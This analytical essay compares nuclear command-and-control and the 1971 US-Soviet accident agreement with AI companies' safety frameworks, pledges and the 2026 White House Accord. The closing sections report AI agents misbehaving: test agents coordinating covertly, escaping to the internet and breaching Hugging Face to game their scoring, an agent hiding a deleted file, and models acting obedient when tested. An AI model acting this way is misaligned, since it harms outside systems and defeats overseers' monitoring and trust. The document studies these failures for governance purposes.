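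By 1968 the instructions went beyond self-defense and, under a plan called Furtherance, provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. That October Johnson's advisers recommended changing them so that commanders could respond to either country separately and would answer a conventional attack without nuclear weapons. A commander following the old instructions could have destroyed a country that had not attacked. Better control over commanders would not have prevented this, because the mistake was in the orders.

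### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver calls the underlying difficulty the "always/never" dilemma. Leaders want their weapons always to work when they order their use, even after a surprise attack, and never to go off by accident or without authority. Many measures that help with one goal make the other harder to achieve. Dispersing bombs to many bases makes them difficult to destroy, but also gives more people access to them. Feaver and Geers add civilian control as a third requirement, since politicians wanted to supervise nuclear weapons more closely than ordinary ones.

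Predelegation favors "always". Coded locks, known as permissive action links, were meant to strengthen "never" without weakening "always" too much. The lock prevents a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code, and modern versions allow only a limited number of tries (Narang, 2020). A base can then keep a bomb ready without its officers being able to use it on their own. If the bombs at Kunsan had had such locks, the major could not have armed them without the code, even if he believed he had the authority to use them.

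This made the dilemma less severe, but someone still had to hold the codes. If only the president has them, an enemy can disarm the country by killing him. If commanders also have them, the locks do not restrain the commanders. Feaver and Geers point out that a commander with advance authority must have everything needed to give a legitimate order, and could therefore make an illegitimate one look legitimate to all subordinates. Locks can reduce the number of people whose judgment matters, perhaps from 77 to seven in the earlier example, but they do not restrain those seven.

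Locks also protect best in peacetime. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the danger of unauthorized launch is greater after a first limited strike, because US safeguards concentrate on preventing use before the president has authorized any. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, similarly argues that a state that lets lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis may escalate to nuclear war even if neither side has crossed the other's red lines.

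### What the 1971 agreement promises

In 1969 the United States and the Soviet Union began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. Officials on both sides soon found that they shared a fear of accidental war, but they wanted different measures against it. According to *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), the Soviets asked for safeguards against unauthorized launches, joint action against attacks by third parties, and limits on submarines and nuclear-armed aircraft. The Americans mainly wanted each side to notify the other of accidents, missile launches toward the other's territory, and interference with warning systems.

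The agreement that the two governments signed on 30 September 1971 was much closer to the American list. Its text is in the State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971).

| Article | What each side undertakes to do | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maintain and improve its arrangements against accidental or unauthorized use, "as it deems necessary" | Safeguards |
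| 2 | Report at once any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that may involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to nuclear war | Immediate notice |
| 2 | Make every effort to render its weapon harmless or destroy it before it does damage | Limiting harm |
| 3 | Report at once if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference, and this could lead to nuclear war | Immediate notice |
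| 4 | Announce in advance any missile launch that will leave its territory in the other's direction | Advance notice |
| 5 | In other unexplained nuclear incidents, act so that the other is less likely to misinterpret its actions | Limiting harm |
| 6 | Use the hotline between the two governments for urgent messages | Communication |
| 7 | Consult about how to carry out the agreement and whether to amend it | Upkeep |

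Articles 8 and 9 give the agreement unlimited duration and bring it into force on signature.

In the 1971 agreement, each side promises to act in certain ways but does not promise that no accident will happen. Articles 2 and 3 would have no purpose if accidents were impossible, and even the duty to disarm a stray weapon requires only "every effort". A Soviet leader could therefore believe an American promise to report an accident without believing that American control was perfect.

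The agreement is also weak in some ways, since it provides for no inspections or penalties and lets each side decide for itself which safeguards are necessary. A launch toward the other side would be hard to hide, so a breach of Article 4 would probably be discovered. But a government that neglected the locks on its weapons or failed to report an odd radar signal might never be found out.

Still, both sides had a selfish reason to report accidents, since neither wanted to face retaliation for an attack it had not made. Suppose Soviet leaders detect an unexplained explosion and think there is a 20% chance that it is the start of an American attack. Under the agreement, they expect the United States to report a real accident 90% of the time and, if it is attacking, to falsely report an accident 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a report lowers the chance of an attack to about 8%, and silence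 raises it to about 64%.

Suppose there were no agreement, and they expected a report of a real accident only three times in ten and of a fake one only one time in ten. A report would still lower the chance to 8%, but silence would raise it only to 24%. The agreement makes reports more common and silence far more alarming. This gives an honest government a strong reason to report, but makes a lost message more dangerous.

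Speed was also a problem. In *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis*, Drennon (1977) told the White House that the Pentagon could send a short hotline message within five minutes of the president's approval, and that translating an incoming message usually took about ten minutes. A missile from a nearby submarine could arrive sooner. In 1976 the two governments therefore agreed on coded messages for six emergencies, with the full texts written in advance. For example, "ATOM 222" meant that warning systems had detected unidentified objects, and "ATOM 444" meant that an unarmed missile had gone off course.

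The agreement was fairly shallow by the standard of Downs and his colleagues, since either government might have tried to explain an accident without it. But good intentions alone do not produce a shared code or a clerk who knows what to do with the message. Both sides have to prepare these before an emergency.

### How the duties have worked in practice

On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack got into the live displays of the North American Aerospace Defense Command. Ten US fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would have commanded a nuclear war, without him on board. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), National Security Adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski was one minute from calling President Jimmy Carter when he learned the alarm was false.

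The United States does not seem to have told Moscow. A few days later the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent Carter a complaint that relied on press reports. Read strictly, Article 3 may not have required a report. No unidentified objects existed, and US commanders had established within six minutes that the data were false, as the State Department told allied governments in its *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979). But a Soviet observer who saw the aircraft take off would not have known that. A quick message would have taken little effort and fitted the purpose of Article 5.

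Brezhnev wrote that "there should be no errors in such matters", a standard that neither government had promised or could meet. The US government replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that its forces were under reliable control. But Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, was writing internally that such false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that complacency about them disturbed him. After three more false alerts the following year, Defense Secretary Harold Brown privately warned Carter that another malfunction might cause another false alert.

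The two American positions could both be true, because staff had caught every false alarm before anyone launched a missile. But the United States was much more open about its errors in private than with the Soviet Union, the country that most needed to understand them. One reason was distrust of Soviet motives. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, wrote in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert* that he thought Brezhnev was starting a propaganda campaign to influence a coming NATO decision on new missiles in Europe. A government that expects its rival to exploit an admission of error has a reason to admit as little as possible.

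An alarm five weeks earlier fit the wording of Article 3 more closely. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, a radar on the West Coast indicated that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom described listening to officers repeat that they had "high confidence in the system" and wondering how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The duty officer decided against alerting Brzezinski and the defense secretary because no second radar had confirmed the track. He was right, but his caution shows why "immediately" is hard to apply, since waiting for confirmation reduces the risk of a false report but may make the report too late to be useful.

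The Soviet Union did report an accident quickly in October 1986, after an explosion in a missile tube aboard the submarine K-219 near Bermuda. The submarine carried about 30 nuclear warheads and sank three days later. According to the National Security Archive (2016), the Soviet Union informed the United States on the day of the explosion. In the minutes in the National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986), Mikhail Gorbachev tells his colleagues that Ronald Reagan had thanked them and that the Americans had offered help.

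The 1971 agreement may have had little to do with this. Nobody mentions it in those minutes, and the Archive credits the coming summit between Gorbachev and Reagan and the lesson of the Chernobyl disaster six months earlier, when secrecy had badly damaged the Soviet reputation. Reagan likewise wrote in his *Diary Entry* (1986), "Seems Chernobyl had an effect."

Routine notices have a much clearer record. In 1987 the two countries agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which are staffed offices with a permanent link between them. Under a protocol reproduced by the United Nations, the missile-launch notices required by Article 4 went through these centers. A 1988 agreement extended the duty to more launches, and Alberque and colleagues report that Russia and the United States still exchange such notices. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, count more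 than 25,000 messages under the New START arms control treaty alone. Staff on both sides test the line every two hours, and they kept it open after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

The channel has also carried at least one urgent message that no treaty required. After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States raised the alert level of its forces, and the direct military link in the Pentagon was down. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the risk reduction center to tell Moscow about the alert and assure it that Russia was not the target.

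In January 1995, Norwegian scientists notified the Russian foreign ministry before launching a research rocket, but the message never reached the staff who watched the radar. President Boris Yeltsin put strategic forces on high alert, and he and his top commanders considered for several minutes whether to activate the briefcases used to order a nuclear strike. Norway was not a party to the 1971 agreement, but the case shows how a notice can fail even when the sender keeps its promise.

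Gottemoeller and Zhukov admit that there is little public evidence on whether the centers prevented an accidental war, because no such war has occurred for comparison. The record does show that two hostile governments can spend decades keeping simple promises to exchange information. The record on embarrassing accidents is much less reassuring, since the best-documented American case led to a complaint and an insult instead of a notice.

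### Commanders and AI models

A developer whose AI agents work without supervision faces some of Eisenhower's problems. It cannot decide every case in advance, so it writes general instructions and hopes the agents will follow the instructions' intent as well as their wording. Many developers put these instructions in a model specification, a statement of how their models should behave. Passwords have the same limit as weapon codes. A developer can keep an agent out of a customer's database by withholding the password, but not if the agent needs the password for its work.

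The duty to give notice carries over less well to AI, because a developer may not know what its agents have done, whereas a nuclear explosion is hard to overlook. In Gray Swan's test, the agent that deleted another team's file finished without reporting it. A promise to report incidents "immediately" means little unless the developer monitors its agents well enough to detect those incidents. This applies both to a company reporting to its customers and to a government using an incident channel with a rival.

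Gates could meet each of the seven commanders, but a developer may run its agents millions of times, so it has to expect some failures. A few failures are tolerable for most tasks, which was never true of nuclear weapons. The comparison is most useful for the few actions where a single failure would be a disaster. For those, the sensible response is to do as Eisenhower did and give as few agents as possible the means to take them.

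Copies of one model are more likely than separate commanders to fail together. Suppose each of seven commanders has a 1% chance of misreading a particular order. If their errors are independent, there is nearly a 7% chance that at least one misreads it, but almost no chance that all seven do. With seven copies of a model that always read the order the same way, the chance of any misreading is only 1%, but if one copy misreads it, they all do. Real copies fall somewhere in between, because their circumstances differ and their outputs vary. Shared errors can also be easier to correct, because a developer that finds a flaw in one copy knows to look for it in the others and can often fix them all at once.

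Commanders reached their posts after superiors had watched them handle smaller responsibilities for decades. They also had families who would die in a nuclear war, and they could expect a court-martial if they disobeyed and survived. A developer has more direct influence over a model, which it can train on thousands of cases and retrain when something goes wrong. But nobody can be sure how the training will carry over to a situation it did not cover, and threatening a model with punishment is a poor substitute for a career spent earning trust.

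A general also needed pilots to fly the bombers, and the flight took hours. The Atlantic commander's orders told him to warn his crews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets. The crews gave the government some protection, but could not be relied on to stop a commander, who could make a false order look genuine. An AI agent can often carry out its own decision within seconds, and any other agents it relies on may be copies of the same model. A developer can restore some of this protection by requiring human approval, or a delay, before an agent does anything it cannot undo. Either one slows the agent down, and speed is often why the customer wanted an agent.

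It should be easier to check a model's answers than a commander's. Gates could ask each commander how he understood his orders, but he could not stage a convincing nuclear attack to see whether the answer was true. A developer can run a model through the same simulated emergency a thousand times, with small changes, and compare its behavior with its answers about what it would do. But as with the cheating tests, the model may recognize the exercise and behave more obediently than it would in a real emergency. LeMay, by contrast, told the commission that he planned to strike first, even though he had every reason to sound obedient.

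## AI companies' safety frameworks and voluntary pledges, 2023 to 2026

AI companies' first joint pledges to the US government were much like the 1971 agreement, in which the two governments promised to take certain steps but did not promise that accidents would stop. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the White House eight voluntary commitments. Among other things, they promised to protect unreleased model weights from theft, to publish what their models could and could not do, and to have people inside and outside the company try to make the models misbehave (known as red-teaming). Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined that September, according to a White House fact sheet copied on Longterm Wiki.

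At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's rules on which tests, safeguards or halts apply as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic had already published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework a few days before the Seoul summit.

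The three frameworks work in much the same way. Each company describes a dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon, and periodically tests its models for it. A model that reaches the threshold for that ability must have stricter safeguards. If these are not ready, the company is supposed to wait.

### What the clauses promise

The wording of these pledges determines how much they depend on a developer's control over its models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophe unless measures were in place to keep the risk acceptable. OpenAI's framework, which Fortune (2026) quoted in July, has a clause about models that reach "Critical", its highest level of risk. The newest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which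 six companies signed in September 2026. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports most of the accord's content.

| Pledge | Key words | Kind of promise |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" | Conduct |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold | Conduct |
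| Anthropic's policy, 2025 | Safeguards that "will keep risks below acceptable levels" | Conduct, with a result inside it |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | "halt further development" at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards | Conduct |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Models must not hack or access systems "in unintended ways" | Result |

None of these clauses promises to pay anybody.

A promise to halt training ought to be the easiest for a developer with imperfect control to keep, because it can stop its own training run whatever its models do. The weak point is the trigger, because the company designs the tests, reads the results and decides whether its model has reached the threshold. If it decides that the model falls just short, it does not have to halt, and outsiders see no breach.

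Under Anthropic's old wording, keeping the promise also depended partly on how its models turned out to behave, because the company could install safeguards in good faith and still find that they did not keep the risk acceptable.

The Accord's clause on hacking depends almost entirely on control. It covers a company that tries to keep its models out of other people's systems and fails. A company that deliberately used its model to break into a rival's computers would arguably not violate the clause, since the intrusion would be intended, though other laws would cover it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects the clause to a series of such failures. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered outside systems without authorization, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed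 similar incidents. Three of the six signatories had therefore recently failed to achieve the result they promised.

### How well companies kept the 2023 pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores the 16 companies that had joined by then against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments, giving credit only for publicly disclosed behavior. The average score was a little over 50%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

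A company that scored zero on that item may still have protected its weights well and kept the details secret, which is sensible for security measures. But outsiders have little reason to rely on a precaution they cannot see, so the score is a fair measure of how much the pledge was worth to them.

High scores also need careful reading, because the rubric measured companies' disclosed conduct rather than their control over their agents. OpenAI led the ranking in 2025 but failed to control its agents in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face. A company can red-team its models, publish the results and score well without being able to predict what its agents will do.

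### How the promises changed

*Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (Iowa Public Radio, July 2026) reported a third-party review's finding that the leading companies had "quietly backed away from some safety protocols". This finding is too general for someone relying on the companies' promises to know which ones to discount. The companies' own revisions are more informative because anyone can compare the old and new wording.

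Anthropic's safety policy is the best-known case. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research center GovAI, explains that the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without such safeguards. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 in February 2026, it called the policy "the voluntary framework we use to mitigate catastrophic risks from AI systems".

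The old policy was also voluntary, so the new label alone changes little, but the structure changed more. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) drops the flat promise to pause and moves towards a promise that the company will explain its actions. It opens with recommendations for the whole industry, then sets out a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports. An appendix covers commitments that relate to competitors.

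MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a Russian-language summary of the announcement, lists Anthropic's reasons for the revision: the thresholds had proved less clear than the company expected, regulation was moving slowly, and a single company could hardly meet the requirements for the highest levels. The first reason is about knowledge and would justify rewriting the thresholds. The other two are about competition, and although they may be true, they are also the reasons one would expect from a company whose promise had become hard to keep.

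Anthropic has also revised the policy more often. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them dated from 24 February to 8 July 2026. Some of these revisions may correct errors or tighten the rules, but a customer who relied on the February text would have had to reread the policy four times by mid-July to keep up with the changes.

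Before its main change in April 2025, OpenAI had said it would release no model above "medium" risk. According to Fortune (2025), it then said it would consider releasing "high risk" models after taking steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The change for "high risk" models is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while the new levels describe what a model can do without them.

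OpenAI's clause about rivals matters more. OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would do so only after confirming the rival's release and lack of comparable safeguards, and judging that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It would also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind likewise wrote in 2025 that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

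A promise with such a clause depends on the least careful competitor. If a sincere company will hold back as long as five rivals do, and each rival independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the promise has a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of surviving. A promisee who needs an 80% chance should refuse the promise, even if the company can prove its own good faith.

Without the clause, a company might well abandon its promise under the same pressure and with less warning. Naming the exception in advance at least lets the promisee know what to watch for. It also gives rivals a reason to keep their safeguards, since each knows that its own lapse would release the others, much as the threat of a price war restrained the firms in Green and Porter's cartel. But the cartel worked because every firm could see the price. Companies cannot easily see whether a rival has weakened its safeguards, and a company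 that wants to relax its own has a motive to assume that the rival has.

### A halt that came due

In the summer of 2026, press reports said that OpenAI had paused a large training run because it had rated an unreleased model, Astra, "Critical" for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's safety framework had committed it to such a pause and that this was the first time the company had paused development for safety reasons.

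OpenAI's own account is more hedged. On 7 August, the company wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra. Eleven days later, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that Astra "may meet" the threshold. It had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. A separate reinforcement learning run, the largest it had planned, was still on hold while OpenAI trained smaller models to see how they behaved.

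Judging by the dates, the rating alone does not seem to have caused the two-week pause. If the pause had ended by the time OpenAI described it on 18 August, it began by 4 August, before the company had reached its conclusion about Astra. OpenAI attributed the pause both to the preliminary evidence about Astra and to the Hugging Face attack in July, although it told Fortune that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

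Whether OpenAI kept the promise depends on how one reads it. OpenAI seems to have done less than the plainest reading requires, but sooner. "Halt further development" suggests that all development stops, but OpenAI continued smaller training runs and some work on Astra that met the new security rules. The clause applies once a model reaches Critical, and OpenAI acted when it could not rule that out. The clause also requires a halt only until the company has *specified* adequate safeguards, not until they are in place.

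The pause still brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to OpenAI. A significant number of projects stayed suspended until the company could move them to more secure systems, and the new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

How much the pause should raise a promisee's trust depends on how likely an insincere company would have been to pause too. Suppose the promisee starts out thinking that OpenAI is as likely as not to take its framework seriously. A company that does would pause 90% of the time in this situation. A company that does not might still pause 30% of the time, because its agents had just attacked another firm and governments were watching. By Bayes' rule, the pause raises trust from 50% to 75%. Without the recent attack and government attention, an insincere company might have paused only 5% of the time, and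 the same pause would have raised trust to about 95%. These numbers are invented, but a pause under scrutiny is still weaker evidence that a company takes its framework seriously, because the company may be responding to the scrutiny.

The new monitoring also shows how a promise about conduct can come to depend on control of the models. AI classifiers monitor the models' internal activity and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. People get involved when the system raises its most serious alert. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the on-call teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the activity. An agent might therefore keep acting for up to an hour after the first suspicion, and longer if the monitoring models miss something. OpenAI expects models "to soon drive most security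 work".

Developers have shown restraint to their own disadvantage in a few other cases. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could not rule this out and treated the doubt as sufficient reason, as OpenAI did a year later. In the strict sense, this kept a promise, because Anthropic's policy at the time required it to show that a model fell below the threshold before using weaker safeguards.

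Anthropic's delay of November 2026 is different because no earlier pledge clearly called for it. The company postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied in January. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

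Nine months after giving up its flat promise to pause, Anthropic paused to a modest extent anyway. This is some evidence that it is willing to accept losses, which matters to anyone relying on its promises. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would pause when someone else chose the moment. It is also hard to judge from outside how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Its shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, and whatever the reason, investors at least did not treat the delay as a disaster.

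### The White House Accord

President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. All of these companies except xAI had joined the 2023 pledges. Amazon and Microsoft, which were in the first group to make those pledges, did not sign the Accord. Trump called the document "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it creates no legal duties, and he told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

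Each company promised four layers of control. It would monitor its models during training and use, and keep them from hacking. An internal team would check that this monitoring worked, and an independent external auditor or evaluator would check it again. An independent board committee would receive reports from everyone involved and see that the company fixed the problems they found.

Apart from the clause on hacking, these commitments all concern the companies' own conduct. But the text was hard to break because it set no deadlines. A company that had hired no auditor by Christmas could say it was still looking. In December the companies agreed to deadlines with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines.

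| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap, with dates, for building technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring minimum standards for these safeguards into force internally |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board meet and check compliance |

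The dates are an improvement because on 1 January anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is, and a company without one won't be able to blame an accident. Some of the items are weaker than they look, though. A company that agrees to announce a roadmap is only promising to make more promises. The companies also write the minimum standards themselves, and they only "aim" to hold the board meeting.

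As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could hire one on time and still have no completed audit for years. The company also chooses its auditor, and an auditor who depends on a client for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The Accord's reported terms include no penalty if the audit goes badly.

An audit can establish that a company's monitoring runs as designed. If the design misses some kinds of misbehavior, the monitoring can pass every check while the agents still break into somebody's computers. The Accord says that its four layers together would give the public confidence that the technology operates as intended, but the last three mainly give confidence in how the company operates.

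### Amodei's proposals for a law

Amodei signed the Accord but told reporters it was only "a start". Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would replace much of this voluntary system. It has five parts, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
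2. Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, or even internal training and use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Evaluators embedded in each company would have "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own successors without human involvement. A much more capable model might have to wait for a set period before it could help to build the next.
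5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry, for example by blocking models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

Stanton quotes him as arguing for legal requirements because, even if most companies operate safely, "the defection of one company" is enough to endanger the public. Conditional pledges have a similar weakness, since one company's defection can release the others. A law would also remove the best excuse for relaxing a pledge, because a company could no longer point to a rival that was free to ignore the same requirements.

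A regulator's power to block internal use of a model matters most where control is poor, because the regulator can keep the model switched off even if nobody knows how to control its behavior. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for such decisions, to prevent arbitrary or secret ones. He considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable. He adds that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a very weak commitment, because its only trigger is the company's own belief.

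Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the plan on its own. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks this is hopelessly little. Even if six more generations of models separated the start of rapid self-improvement from its dangerous end, which he considers optimistic, the waits would add only 84 days in all. Amodei, in a passage Häggström quotes, called the wait an experiment and "a first small step". A company might start small because a longer wait would harm it too much unless others waited too, or because it would rather be asked to wait than actually wait.

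A company's support for regulation needs the same scrutiny as its other promises. An earlier draft bill from Anthropic leaked in autumn 2026. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) judged it "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so much existing state law.

### Can a company be bound by rules it can rewrite?

The case against revisable pledges is that they leave a company's options open, whereas the commitments Schelling described worked by removing options. Revision is also harder to punish than breach, because a company about to cross a threshold can move it and keep a perfect record of compliance. By this argument, a pledge holds only while keeping it requires no sacrifice, which is when no pledge is needed. Anthropic's February 2026 revision closely fits this argument, since by the company's own account the old requirements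 had become nearly impossible to meet alone.

One argument for letting companies revise their frameworks is that in 2023 nobody knew enough to write permanent rules. For example, before the summer of 2026 OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, and did not cover every training run and test in which models used tools. The Hugging Face attack came from agents in a test. OpenAI concluded that it needed to go beyond its existing framework, and a company that could not revise its framework would have been stuck with the gap. Fixed rules can also be too strict and force a company to halt because of a badly designed test.

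Both arguments are partly right, and an invented example shows when each is stronger. A model reaches a threshold at which the company has promised to halt. By halting, the company would lose 10 and, if the danger is real, prevent harm worth 40. On its own, the company would always revise the rule instead of halting, because it would bear the loss from halting, while people outside the company would bear most of the harm. The third row of the table adds an outside reviewer who must approve any revision and judges the danger correctly nine times in ten.

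| Average gain to society | Danger real half the time | Danger real one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can revise the rule | 10 | −6 |
| The company can revise it freely | 0 | 0 |
| The reviewer must approve a revision | 13 | 1.8 |

The rigid rule is better than no rule if the chance that the danger is real is greater than one in four, and worse otherwise. The freely revisable rule is worthless whether or not the danger is real, as its critics say. Revision becomes useful when someone other than the company decides whether to allow it, but the result depends heavily on the reviewer. A reviewer who approves every request makes the rule freely revisable again, and one whom the company selects and pays may come to do the same.

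The law already makes safety frameworks partly binding. The European Union's AI Act requires frontier developers to adopt one, as Fortune noted in July. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. They can still change it, but they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

A company could bind itself further without a law. It could promise that no revision takes effect for 90 days, or that it will not loosen a threshold while it is testing a model against it. Either promise would still have allowed Anthropic to rewrite its policy in February 2026 and OpenAI to extend its monitoring in August, since the delay need not apply to stricter rules. Either would stop a company from loosening a threshold in the same week that its newest model reached it.

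## OpenAI's assurances and its agents' attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI also described its safety precautions publicly outside its framework. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit in November 2026, the company had repeatedly said that it monitored its models robustly, and had also said that it tested them in sandboxes (computing environments sealed off from the outside world) strong enough to contain them. These are the state's paraphrases, and OpenAI may dispute them.

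Such statements describe present precautions and are not strictly promises about the future, but people rely on them much as they rely on promises. They also matter to people who have no deal with OpenAI. A customer who doubts the company's control of its models can refuse to buy its products, but a website owner has no similar way to opt out of sharing the internet with its experiments.

OpenAI also had some binding duties. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report, describes an agreement that Bonta signed when he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025. The agreement required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. This duty covers OpenAI's own conduct, so an attack by its agents would not by itself breach it.

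### What the agents did

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone, without access to the internet. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that about 1,200 of them communicated with one another, and that about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

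The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had solved before the attack, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Many agents already had the code they needed but thought the scoring system might check how they had got it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents got their code, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

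Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and some recognized that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it should not harm real systems and paused, then continued when another agent gave it permission. Others refused to take part, but this did little to protect Hugging Face because the agents that took part could carry out the attack without them.

### Test models and released products

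The attack did not break a promise about how ChatGPT behaves for its customers, because the agents ran on experimental models that OpenAI was testing, not its released products. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, but OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

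OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Suppose an agent without them attacks in 10% of hard runs (an invented figure). A hundredfold reduction would lower that to 0.1%, which still leaves a 63% chance of at least one attack in 1,000 hard runs. OpenAI could then honestly promise that its product will rarely attack, but not that it never will.

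The comparison also suggests that much of OpenAI's control comes from the safeguards around a model rather than from the model itself. If so, a promise about a released model holds only while those safeguards stay on. OpenAI had a sensible reason to remove them for the test, since it is hard to measure a dangerous ability while blocking it. But removing them makes testing one of the most dangerous things a developer does with a model, and a promise limited to released products does not cover it.

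### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI had several chances to notice what its agents were doing. OpenAI says that in late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert and responders traced it to the agents' messages, but on-call staff decided not to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 5 July, after the agents overloaded an internal service, the security team opened an incident, fixed the flaws it knew about and rebuilt the service. The leaders handling that incident did not understand what the messages meant, and the tests resumed.

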